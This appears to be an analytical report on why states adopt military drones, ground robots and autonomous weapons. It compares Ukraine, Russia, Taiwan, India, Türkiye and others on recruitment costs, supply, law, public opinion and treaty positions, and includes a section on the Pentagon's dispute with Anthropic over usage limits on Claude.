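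Monthly Ukrainian drone hits on Russian ground robots fell from 460 in January to 215 in March, then rose to 511 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026). In February, SpaceX cut off unregistered Starlink satellite terminals, which Russian troops were using in Ukraine. The cutoff may have kept Russia from using some of its robots, but mud or a change in what Ukrainian pilots chose to attack could also explain the fall.

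### What a Russian soldier costs

Russia fills its army mainly by paying volunteers, so its shortage of soldiers has made recruiting more expensive. *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high* (Kluge, 2026) estimates from regional budgets that Russia signed 327,000 contracts in the first eleven months of 2026, 12% fewer than a year earlier, while spending on recruitment rose by 28%. Each recruit therefore cost about 45% more. The average regional bonus reached 1.68 million rubles on 1 December, up from 1.28 million. The federal government adds 400,000 rubles, twice its earlier rate (Militarnyi, *Study*, 2026). Together, the two payments are worth about €22,600 at the July 2026 exchange rate.

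Recruiters are also getting more expensive. In September the Irkutsk region offered them a record $18,000 commission for enlisting a foreigner, according to The Moscow Times' *Siberia’s Irkutsk Region Offers Military Recruiters Record $18K Commission for Enlisting Foreigners* (2026).

Official figures show a smaller fall. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian regions raise military recruitment bonuses as enlistment falls* (2026) cites former president Dmitry Medvedev's figure of around 200,000 contracts in the first half of the year, down from more than 210,000 a year earlier. In December 2025, ISW (2025) judged that voluntary recruitment was close to exhaustion and expected Putin to call up reservists. But roughly 1,000 volunteers a day still signed contracts through much of 2026, for higher bonuses.

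Janis Kluge, a researcher in Berlin, told Meduza's *Russia's military recruitment numbers remain steady* (2026) that recruitment was the "Achilles' heel" of Russia's war, but also considers the possibility that the army needs fewer recruits. In *Federal budget data shows 71,216 new contract soldiers in Q1 2026*, Kluge (2026) uses death payments in 17 regions to estimate that about 9,000 Russian soldiers are killed a month. With 30,000 recruits a month, the army shrinks only if deaths and crippling wounds exceed that number, so it might still be growing. Kluge thinks a recruitment problem is more likely, because an army with enough soldiers would have little reason to keep raising its bonuses.

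### Does Russia refute the other explanations?

The casualty and shortage explanations would be refuted if Russia had replaced soldiers with machines as readily as Ukraine without sharing Ukraine's reasons. Russia's attack drones don't show this, because an FPV drone mostly does the work of a shell or a missile, and even an army that didn't care about its own soldiers would want it. Ground robots do replace soldiers, and Russia seems to be well behind Ukraine in those.

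The cost formula suggests why Russia uses ground robots at all. In Russia, part of V, the cost of losing a soldier, is a bill. The family of a soldier killed in action is usually entitled to more than 10 million rubles, and a replacement costs another 2 million in bonuses. That makes about 12 million rubles, or roughly $150,000, before any political or moral cost. In the earlier invented example, with four operators replacing four soldiers at $3,000 a month each, the machine is cheaper once V exceeds

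30,000 / (4 × 0.05 − 4 × 0.005) ≈ $167,000.

Russia would be just below that threshold, and rising bonuses move it closer. The inputs are invented, so the match is weak evidence. But a government can act as if it were averse to casualties simply because it has to pay for them.

Politics may matter as well, because the deaths that Russian leaders fear may be those of people who did not volunteer. The General Staff of the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *interim estimate of the combat losses of the russian army* puts Russian losses at about 1,545,950 soldiers killed and wounded. Yet the Kremlin has avoided another large mobilisation since autumn 2022, and instead pays more each year to recruit men from poorer regions, prisoners and foreigners. France similarly protected its conscripts in Algeria.

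Russia and Ukraine fight on the same battlefield, with the same jamming, mud and drones, but differ in population and tolerance of losses. Comparing them supports both explanations for ground robots, but other differences could also account for the result, such as the sanctions that restrict Russia's access to electronics and Ukraine's use of Starlink. Comparing Russia in 2021 with Russia in 2025 is cleaner. The government was the same and the population much the same, but Russia went from having few armed drones to using vast numbers of them, most obviously because of the war.

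### Taiwan and India

Taiwan and India both have territorial disputes with a powerful neighbour, but neither is fighting a full-scale war. They differ greatly in how many recruits they can expect. Taiwan had about 206,000 births in 2005 and 108,000 in 2025, so the number of people reaching military age will nearly halve over twenty years. When India's air force opened about 3,000 short-term posts in 2022, nearly 750,000 people applied. The Indian army has many vacancies, but largely because it stopped recruiting for two years during the pandemic.

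Taiwan faces demographic decline and India does not, yet both are buying drones, mainly to watch or attack the enemy rather than to replace soldiers. This suggests that demographic decline is not the main reason for adoption. In November 2025, Taiwan's government proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion, with plans for about 200,000 drones. Many would be used to attack an invasion fleet, which Taiwan would need to do even if it had twice as many conscripts. To address its shortage of soldiers, Taiwan extended conscription from four months to a year in 2024.

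India acquired drones after clashes with China and Pakistan. After its soldiers fought Chinese troops in the Himalayas in 2020, it leased two large American surveillance drones under emergency rules. In May 2025 it fought Pakistan for four days, and Indian officials said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones in one night. Within weeks the Defence Ministry had signed emergency contracts that included drones and loitering munitions, and that July the army announced drone platoons that add machines to its infantry battalions without removing soldiers.

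The comparison suggests that a country under threat will adopt drones whether or not it is running out of recruits. It also shows that urgency depends heavily on actual fighting. Taiwan probably faces a more serious threat from China than any that India faces, yet the opposition majority in Taiwan's parliament held up the special budget for months. The two countries also differ in that India has nuclear weapons and long land borders, while Taiwan is an island that could be cut off from suppliers.

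### Türkiye and the refusal to sell

Türkiye is more like India in its supply of recruits. It has one of the largest armies in NATO, and in 2019 it cut compulsory service from twelve months to six, which suggests it was not short of soldiers. Both countries also fought long insurgencies. Türkiye's fight against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) began in 1984. PKK fighters attacked remote mountain outposts and killed many conscripts. Drones that could watch the mountains for hours offered a way to find the fighters before they attacked.

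Access to imports sets India and Türkiye apart. India could buy reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions from Israel. Türkiye ordered ten Israeli Herons in 2005 but received the last of them only around 2010, and its relations with Israel then collapsed. The United States would not sell Türkiye armed Predators or Reapers. Turkish companies developed their own drones, and the Bayraktar TB2 began striking PKK fighters in 2016. India's own long-range drone project missed its altitude and endurance requirements, and the government downgraded it in 2024.

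The two cases suggest that a threatened state can be pushed to build its own drone industry when foreign suppliers refuse to sell it drones it would otherwise have imported. They cannot show that refusal is enough, because many states have failed to obtain armed drones and never built any, and Türkiye also had capable engineers and a government willing to buy early models less advanced than American ones.

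### When adoption makes war more likely

Threat may lead a state to adopt autonomous military systems, but having them may also make the state readier to fight, as Sauer and Schörnig argue. Wilmes (2024) raises the same possibility in a study of arms races in autonomous systems.

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation submitted in 2023, examines the problem with a game-theoretic model in which two major powers confront each other over a third country, and each chooses its action with the other's likely response in mind. Autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of success, reducing the economic cost of war, or increasing the political benefits of fighting.

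A simplified calculation, which leaves out the other side's response, shows how the mechanisms work. Suppose an attacker values victory at 100, has a 50% chance of winning, and expects losses of 55 from the war. The expected gain of 50 is less than the expected losses, so it stays at peace. It would attack if robots raised its chance of winning to 60%, reduced its losses by 10, or added a political benefit of 10. If it expected losses of 90, none of these changes alone would be enough. This fits the dissertation's conclusion that none of the effects is guaranteed and each adds only a marginal incentive.

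The dissertation also found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Moral arguments had the most influence. This is evidence against the idea that robots make a war more popular in Russia, though they could still make it cheaper or easier to win.

It advises the United States to improve its prospects of success and reduce the cost of mobilising, rather than the economic cost of fighting. A country that can send forces quickly and cheaply makes more believable promises to defend another, and is therefore more likely to deter an attacker.

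Unmanned systems can also keep an incident from growing into a war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said that the expected 150 deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. He might have decided differently if a crew had died.

The order of events helps separate cause from effect in some countries. Russia had few armed drones when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so its drones did not cause the invasion, and Türkiye's war with the PKK began three decades before the TB2. Timing does not settle the question for Azerbaijan, which bought TB2s in 2020 and launched an offensive against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh that September. The drones may have persuaded Azerbaijan's leaders that they could win, or the leaders may have bought the drones because they had already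 decided to fight.

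## Technology supply, law and public opinion

Azerbaijan could go to war with TB2s in 2020 because Türkiye was willing to sell them. A country that needs machines must also be able to build or buy them, and its laws, suppliers and voters must let it use them. Supply affects P, the price of a machine in the cost formula. If a country has no engineers who can build a drone and nobody will sell it one, P is in practice infinite, and the army will keep using soldiers however scarce they are.

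### Two statistical studies of drone adoption

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, assembled the first systematic data set on the spread of drones and found that adoption depends on both a state's demand for drones and its ability to get them. States with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones, which supports the view that exposure to threats is a cause of adoption. Technological capacity strongly predicted whether a state would obtain the most sophisticated models.

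Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that democratic leaders may want to avoid casualties, while autocrats may like a weapon that headquarters can watch and control directly, because armies sometimes turn on their rulers.

A test for a linear trend can easily miss a U-shaped pattern like this. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of autocracies, 5% of mixed regimes and 20% of democracies have an armed drone programme. A straight line fitted to those three points is flat. A researcher who tested only whether drone programmes become more common as countries become more democratic would find no effect, even though autocracies and democracies are four times as likely as mixed regimes to have one.

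The second study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), covers only armed drones, from 1994 to 2019. It follows countries over time and examines whether they pursued and obtained these drones, which roughly correspond to the first two stages of adoption. Regime type had no significant effect through 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely than democracies to pursue and obtain armed drones, which the study attributes to China's entry into the export market. States that seek status were also more likely to pursue them.

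These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that democracies adopt first because their voters punish casualties. But the absence of an effect before 2011 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only three countries had armed drones by then, according to Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. They were the United States, Britain and Israel, all of them democracies. If half of all states were democracies and regime type made no difference, the chance that all three adopters would be democratic is

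0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

The usual threshold for statistical significance is 5%, so even a perfect record for democracies would have failed this simple test. The result for pursuit is probably based on more cases, since some states try for years to get armed drones without success.

### How Chinese exports changed who could buy

A supply shock is a sudden change in who can buy a technology, such as when a new exporter enters the market. Before China began selling armed drones, the main obstacle for buyers was the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among exporters. Its members agree to refuse almost all sales of unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States is a member and China is not. Because the United States sold armed drones to only a few close allies, an autocracy that could not build its own had almost no one to buy them from.

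Eighteen more countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, an average of two a year, compared with three in total from 1994 to 2010. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq and Nigeria all bought Chinese models and used armed drones in war. China's entry as an exporter helped non-democracies more than democracies because earlier exporters had refused them more often, so more of them could obtain drones even if their demand had not grown.

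Greater demand could also explain the break in 2011, the year of the Arab uprisings. Wars followed in Libya, Syria, Yemen and Iraq, so several Middle Eastern governments had more use for armed drones just as China began to offer them. A statistical model can control for terrorism and other threats, but it cannot fully separate two changes that affected many of the same countries in the same years. American refusals to sell drones are better evidence that supply mattered. Jordan, an American ally, bought Chinese CH-4 drones after Washington turned down its request for Predators.

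Jordan put its CH-4 drones up for sale in 2019. It would still count as an adopter in a data set that records only first acquisitions, although its air force evidently did not find the aircraft worth keeping. The finding on status has a similar weakness, because prestige may be enough to make a country start a programme or display weapons in a parade, but it is a poor reason to rely on them in battle.

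### What the drone studies leave out

Both studies cover drones, the second only armed ones. A country that flies four Reapers with a ground crew of a hundred counts as an adopter, while one that uses thousands of supply robots and no drones does not. Neither study measures how many decisions a force has delegated to software, so casualty aversion or a shortage of soldiers could strongly affect delegation without the effect appearing in the results.

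Neither abstract lists a shortage of soldiers or an ageing population among the causes of adoption. The main findings support threat exposure as a cause but do not establish whether these two conditions matter. The effect of a shortage would be hard to detect in the adoption of armed drones of that period, because those drones needed large crews.

The second study also ends before two further changes in supply. Türkiye became a major exporter after 2019 and sold to democracies such as Poland as well as to autocracies, which may have reduced the lead of the non-democracies. Then the war in Ukraine made small drones and ground robots important. The drone analyst Samuel Bendett, quoted by UNITED24 Media, describes Ukraine's ground robots as relatively simple machines with many commercial parts. A state needs far less technological capacity to assemble such a robot than to build a Reaper, so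 capacity should be a weaker predictor of which states adopt cheap machines, though it may still predict which states can make them autonomous.

Older research on mechanisation is closer to the question of replacing soldiers. Sechser and Saunders (2010), in *The Army You Have*, studied what determined how far armies mechanised between 1979 and 2001. Mechanisation changes the mix of vehicles and soldiers throughout an army, so it can be measured by degree, whereas a country either has armed drones or does not. A similar measure for unmanned systems, such as ground robots per thousand soldiers, would distinguish Ukraine from a country with a few prototypes. The comparison is limited because tanks still have crews, so an army can mechanise completely without taking anyone off the battlefield.

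### American money and Ukrainian numbers

The United States has the engineers, companies and money to build ground robots, so lack of supply cannot explain why it has so few. In *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, Croxton (2026) attributes part of the contrast with Ukraine to design, since many American robots are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys.

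The "more than $115 million" that the Pentagon committed to ground robots in fiscal 2026 is probably an incomplete total. Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Experience Prompts Pentagon to Expand UGV Use* (2026) puts spending on one programme alone, ROGUE Fires, at about $92 million. These are driverless trucks that each carry two anti-ship missiles. Adding Overland AI's supply robots and obstacle-breaching contracts gives

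92 + 25 + 34 = $151 million.

The lower total may leave out ROGUE Fires because it is also a missile programme. Without it, the named contracts fit easily within that total, even with the nearly $20 million that the Marine Corps agreed to pay in June for air defence vehicles. That was the service's first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles, according to *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026). Either total is small beside Ukraine's orders, and the American money buys far fewer machines.

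The two armies also expect to lose robots at different rates. Suppose an onboard computer and sensors for autonomous driving add $20,000 to the price of a robot. If the robot survives 100 missions, autonomy costs $200 a mission. If it survives four, as robots near Kupiansk now do, autonomy costs $5,000 a mission. Bendett says that Ukraine and Russia both want robots that are easy to replace. Byron Boots, the chief executive of Overland AI, argues for autonomy on the grounds that soldiers train to complete missions when they are cut off from communications, and robots should meet the same standard. His company sells the software, but an American army planning for a war with heavy jamming has good reason to agree, though it does not yet know how long its robots would last in one.

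The United States also wants large numbers of aerial systems. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth expects hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions later. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $53.6 billion for this effort.

| Purpose | Request, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
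| Defence against unmanned systems | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Software that lets machines work together | $4.5 billion |
| Institutions and personnel | $4.3 billion |

Hegseth wants a one-time payment of roughly another $50 billion. The $115 million for ground robots is about 0.2% of the $53.6 billion, although one figure is committed money and the other is a request for the following year. Ground robots take over some of the most dangerous work on land, so they should get a larger share if the wish to protect soldiers were driving American purchases. These priorities better fit a country that has seen cheap drones transform a war and expects to fight at sea or from the air.

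Hegseth is also trying to overcome the resistance of the services, which slowed earlier American drone programmes. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be the twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Such commands direct forces from several services and report to the defence secretary, so this one could request machines that no single service wants, though Congress would still have to fund them. Project Agincourt is the Pentagon office setting up the command, and Vincent reports that its leaders issued the memo with the deadlines.

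### Treaty talks and the states that oppose binding rules

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Instead, a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains.

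In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favour of binding rules, though Jurist notes that this includes states merely open to negotiating them. The table shows the positions of some of the main states. Most come from Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Israel's comes from Mills's *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (2026).

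| State | Position in November 2026 | Security situation |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Ireland, New Zealand | Among seven states leading the push for a binding treaty | No hostile neighbour |
| Ukraine | Supports or is open to a new protocol | Under invasion |
| China | Supports or is open to a new protocol | Disputes with several neighbours |
| South Korea, Japan, Türkiye | Prefer a non-binding text | Hostile or unstable neighbours |
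| Britain, France, Germany | Prefer a non-binding text | NATO members worried about Russia |
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms | No threat of invasion |
| Israel | Opposes a binding treaty | Repeated wars |
| Russia | Opposes a binding treaty and led the objections | At war by its own choice |

The states pushing hardest for a treaty are mostly ones that feel safe, as would be expected if exposure to threats drives opposition. But Ukraine, the most exposed state, is open to binding rules, while the United States, which faces little risk of invasion, is not. Having an arms industry that can develop autonomous systems seems to explain opposition slightly better, although China and Ukraine both have such an industry and are not among the opponents.

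China and Ukraine may be able to support a treaty without giving up much. In 2018 China proposed classing a weapon as unacceptable only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. A ban on those terms would exempt almost any weapon with an off switch. Ukraine can side with its European partners knowing that Russia has a veto. A state's vote in Geneva is therefore weak evidence of what it would give up.

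No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons, so treaty law also cannot explain why some countries are now adopting them faster than others. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Such a treaty would normally bind only the states that ratified it, however, and its opponents include several of the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons.

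### National rules on human control

National rules already apply, but the best-known, the American directive on autonomous weapons, gives commanders wide discretion. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. Under the 2023 text, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding.

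The exceptions cover situations where a delay would be most dangerous. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or mass attacks need no special review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review of other weapons if the military need is urgent. The rule could therefore slow the development of a new weapon in peacetime, but the exceptions allow the Pentagon to move faster in a war.

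The new version that President Trump ordered in June 2026 may loosen these terms. Trump also told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). Reviewers can apply a rule consistently only if they know which weapons it covers, but according to Just Security, there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

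Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that use AI. That may mean that a person approves each target in one situation but only sets limits in advance in another. Such wording lets a government delegate more to machines without changing its policy. It also makes countries difficult to compare by their rules, since two armies with the same wording can give machines very different amounts of freedom.

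Germany's long dispute over arming drones shows that domestic objections can delay even a much simpler step than autonomy, one in which a person would control every shot. The coalition that took office in December 2021 agreed to allow armed drones under conditions. In April 2022, about six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, parliament's budget committee approved the money for the drones' missiles. The agreement came before the invasion, so fear of Russia did not cause the change of policy, though it probably helped the purchase win approval.

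### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers can set their own limits. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

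In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

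Courts have disagreed about whether the exclusion was legal. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government in a parallel case, finding that it had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits it has already declared is not the kind of risk the law covers.

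On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood when Morse wrote on 20 November.

The government's argument has some merit in general, because a commander who relies on software in battle needs to know that it will not refuse a task halfway through. But Anthropic had stated its limits in the contract, so the Pentagon could have used Claude for permitted work and bought another product for the rest. By removing Claude altogether, the department gave up a planning and analysis tool that the company was willing to supply.

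The dispute has probably done little to delay autonomous weapons. The software that guides a drone to a tank is a small image-recognition program that runs on board and doesn't need a large language model like Claude. Such models are more useful for sorting intelligence or proposing targets, and Anthropic's competitors can supply them. A company's refusal matters most when no one else offers a close substitute. The United States could refuse to sell Türkiye its Predator drones because few others made anything comparable, but that refusal helped create a Turkish drone industry.

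A smaller country would have less power over its suppliers. The Pentagon can threaten an American company with the loss of government business, but a foreign ministry of defence that rents the same model may have to accept the company's terms. Dependence on foreign AI may therefore limit what some armies delegate to machines, even if their own laws allow more.

### What the public would accept

In surveys, the public is more tolerant of military AI than the campaign against killer robots might suggest. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses involved lethal force and three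 did not, and the uses within each group gave the machine increasing freedom.

| Freedom given to the machine | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Proposes, and a person decides | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

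The system that destroys enemy units by itself was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). The question describes it as a "defense system", and Jungherr and colleagues expect more principled opposition to an offensive weapon. Support for the other uses was comparatively high everywhere.

They then estimated what predicts a respondent's average support across the six uses. A rise of one point, on a seven-point scale, in the belief that AI benefits society went with 0.45 points more support. The figure for a hawkish view of military force was 0.17. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top is six points, so the full effects are

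6 × 0.45 = 2.7 points for belief in AI's benefits, and

6 × 0.17 ≈ 1.0 point for hawkishness.

Moral opposition to machines that kill by themselves had almost no relation to support for the six uses of AI taken together, though it did reduce support for autonomous killing. A public that dislikes autonomous killing may therefore accept AI for surveillance and planning without much protest, and a government could introduce those uses first.

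Threat has only a small influence on these answers. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrust Russia were more supportive of military AI, but even in Finland the difference between complete trust and complete distrust was only about 0.3 points. People with more confidence in the international order were also more supportive, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Taiwan and Finland both have a threatening neighbour, yet Taiwanese respondents distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses than Europeans did.

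Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Such small national differences in opinion are unlikely to explain why one army runs 30,000 robot missions a month and another has a few prototypes. However, the survey did not include Ukraine, Israel, South Korea or Russia, and a war at home might change opinion more than distrust of a distant power does.

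The type of enemy may not matter much to public opinion on autonomous weapons. In an experiment reported in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues asked people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about these weapons, and varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The difference had no significant effect. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed opinions in similar ways in all four countries, much as warnings about civilian deaths did in the experiment in Italy, Poland and Germany.

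Support was highest in China in this experiment and also high there in the nine-country survey. Some of the difference may arise because respondents in an autocracy are reluctant to criticise the army. Either way, a Chinese government that wanted to delegate more to machines would have less to fear from voters than a German one. Public opinion is therefore most likely to slow delegation in democracies at peace, and for lethal weapons rather than military AI in general.

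### Have rules delayed a state under attack?

There is no well-documented case of a rule on human control delaying an autonomous weapon that a state under attack wanted to use. Ukraine is the best place to look for one, but its robot makers complain about taxes and slow contracts, and its engineers about computing power and jamming. These obstacles would exist without any law on autonomous weapons. The lack of a known case does not prove that it has never happened, because a commander who held back a weapon on legal advice might never say so in public.

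Countries that accept a weapons ban when they feel safe may leave it when they feel threatened, as the treaty banning anti-personnel mines shows. In June 2025, Ukrainian President Zelensky signed a decree to leave the treaty. A country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends, but Ukraine declared its obligations suspended. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states also decided to leave that year, although they were not at war. A treaty on autonomous weapons might come under the same pressure, especially if one side in a war had never joined.

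A government can set aside its own rules more easily than another country's. Ukraine received German Gepard anti-aircraft guns in 2022 and used them to shoot down Shahed drones, but much of the ammunition came from Switzerland, which cited its neutrality and refused to let Germany pass it on. The German manufacturer Rheinmetall had to set up a new production line, whose first rounds reached Ukraine in September 2023. The Swiss rule did not concern autonomy, but an export ban on guidance software or computer chips could delay an autonomous weapon in the same way.

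## Where AI autonomy is likely to be deployed first

Rules on human control have rarely restrained an army at war, so a forecast of where autonomy will be deployed first has to start from the specific military task. The same army may let software shoot down a drone but require a person to aim weapons at people.

### Seven tasks compared

A task should be easy to delegate to a machine if mistakes have minor consequences, the setting is predictable, and the machine would free many people for other work.

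| Task | Cost of an error | Predictability of the setting | People freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a fixed border | Low for a false alarm, very high for a missed attack | High: the same ground every day | Many |
| Intercepting drones | Low over the front, high near airliners | Fairly high: few other objects in the sky | Few |
| Guiding the last stretch of an attack | Medium: a person has already picked the target | Medium | Few |
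| Patrolling at sea | Medium: a collision, or a clash with a neighbour | High in open water, lower in busy straits | A crew per vessel |
| Carrying supplies and wounded | Low for supplies, high for the wounded | Low, except on mapped routes | Many |
| Clearing mines | High: a missed mine kills whoever follows | Medium: mines vary, but the work is slow | Few, though in great danger |
| Choosing human targets | Very high: dead civilians or surrendering soldiers | Low | Few |

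Armies have taken autonomy further in interception and terminal guidance than in guarding fixed borders, although on these ratings they should have started with borders. Interception and terminal guidance free few people, but short warning times and jamming forced armies to automate them. A guard can still watch a border camera over a cable, so an army can put off replacing that guard.

Interception is probably where delegation will spread fastest. In June 2026 Ukraine's Third Army Corps presented an air defence robot that can detect, track and engage targets by itself, according to Asia Times. A representative of Brave1 told the outlet that AI-enabled robots were already engaging Shaheds, though it is unclear whether a person approves each shot. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands a Ukrainian robot unit, told Janes that he wants a mobile, autonomous defence against FPV drones. If a soldier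 spots a drone 200 metres away flying towards him at 25 metres a second, it arrives in eight seconds. A mistaken shot over the front usually wastes some ammunition or destroys a friendly drone.

Automating supply work frees far more people, but the software works better in the air than on the ground. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and a group of cargo drones flies there without satellite navigation. The operator steers each drone only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, although extra drones or crews may explain part of the gain.

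An AI system drove Ukrainian ground robots along a front-line route for 17 hours, according to the system's maker, whose claim is reported in Euromaidan Press' *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (2026). Human operators would need more than two eight-hour shifts to steer for that long. They usually steer the robots through Starlink, which Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* calls the army's standard method of remote control. Software that could drive through a gap in coverage would be useful even if it didn't free any operators for other work.

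Mine clearing and other engineering work are attractive jobs for robots because they are so dangerous, but the same danger destroys the robots. A soldier in the 3rd Assault Brigade told Asia Times that Russian FPV drones attack any robot that rolls out to lay wire in front of the trenches. Sea patrol is easier to automate because a boat has room for a large computer and no craters to cross. Singapore already uses unmanned boats in one of the world's busiest straits.

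Militaries will probably automate the choice of human targets last, at least officially. Small Wars Journal quotes a Ukrainian official who called it "a very dangerous development" to let ground robots decide to kill, because children and elderly people still live in the contested areas. According to the Lowy Institute, DevDroid's armed robots use AI to help an operator find people at longer range. Russia may let machines choose human targets sooner. Defense One (2026) reports that the Lancet navigates its final approach by matching camera images to stored maps, and that this works well enough for Russia because its forces worry less about hitting the wrong target.

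### Scores for nine countries

The scores below run from 0 to 3 and describe December 2026. The demographic decline score follows a fixed rule based on the change in births over the previous twenty years: 0 means no fall, 1 a fall of up to 25%, 2 a fall of up to 40%, and 3 a larger fall. For threat exposure, 3 means a large-scale war, 2 means a hostile state claims territory or threatens to attack, and 1 means there are disputes with little prospect of invasion. The casualty aversion scores are the least certain because several of these countries have not fought a war for decades.

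| Country | Casualty aversion | Manpower shortage | Demographic decline | Threat exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 2: spares men under 25, but takes heavy losses | 3: brigades at about half strength | 3: births down by more than half | 3: under invasion |
| Russia | 1: accepts heavy losses, at a price | 2: recruits cost more each year | 1: births down by less than a quarter | 3: at war by choice |
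| Israel | 3: elites want to avoid losses | 2: about 12,000 soldiers short | 0: births rising | 3: repeated wars since 2023 |
| South Korea | 2: conscripts' families vote | 2: about 50,000 short | 3: births down by just over 40% | 2: North Korea |
| Taiwan | 2: conscripts' families vote | 2: had to lengthen service | 3: births down by almost half | 2: China claims the island |
| Japan | 3: no combat deaths since 1945 | 2: misses recruiting targets badly | 2: births down by about a third | 2: North Korean missiles, disputed islands |
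| Singapore | 2: a small conscript force | 1: conscripts fill most posts | 1: births down by about a fifth | 1: no open enemy |
| United States | 3: spends heavily to save soldiers | 1: mainly specialists | 1: births down by about an eighth | 1: fights abroad |
| China | 1: little recent evidence | 0: no known general shortage | 3: births down by about half | 1: disputes, but little risk of invasion |

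A country also needs machines and permission to use them. A supply score of 3 means a strong domestic industry, 2 means an industry with important gaps, and 1 means heavy dependence on imports. A permission score of 3 means few visible limits on delegating decisions to machines, 2 means limits mainly on lethal decisions, and 1 means wider restrictions.

| Country | Supply | Permission |
|---|---|---|
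| Ukraine | 3: makes drones by the million | 2: officials oppose robots that decide to kill |
| Russia | 2: mass production, but poor links for ground robots | 3: few visible limits |
| Israel | 3: a leading exporter | 2: accepts automatic defences more readily than attacks |
| South Korea | 2: strong industry, little computing power | 2: favours non-binding rules |
| Taiwan | 2: makes advanced chips, but few drones | 2: public fairly open to military AI |
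| Japan | 1: imports its large drones | 1: long-standing limits on offensive weapons |
| Singapore | 2: builds boats, buys large aircraft | 2: little open opposition |
| United States | 3: advanced industry, few cheap machines | 2: reviews, with broad exceptions |
| China | 3: largest maker of small drones | 2: no voters to persuade, but tight party control |

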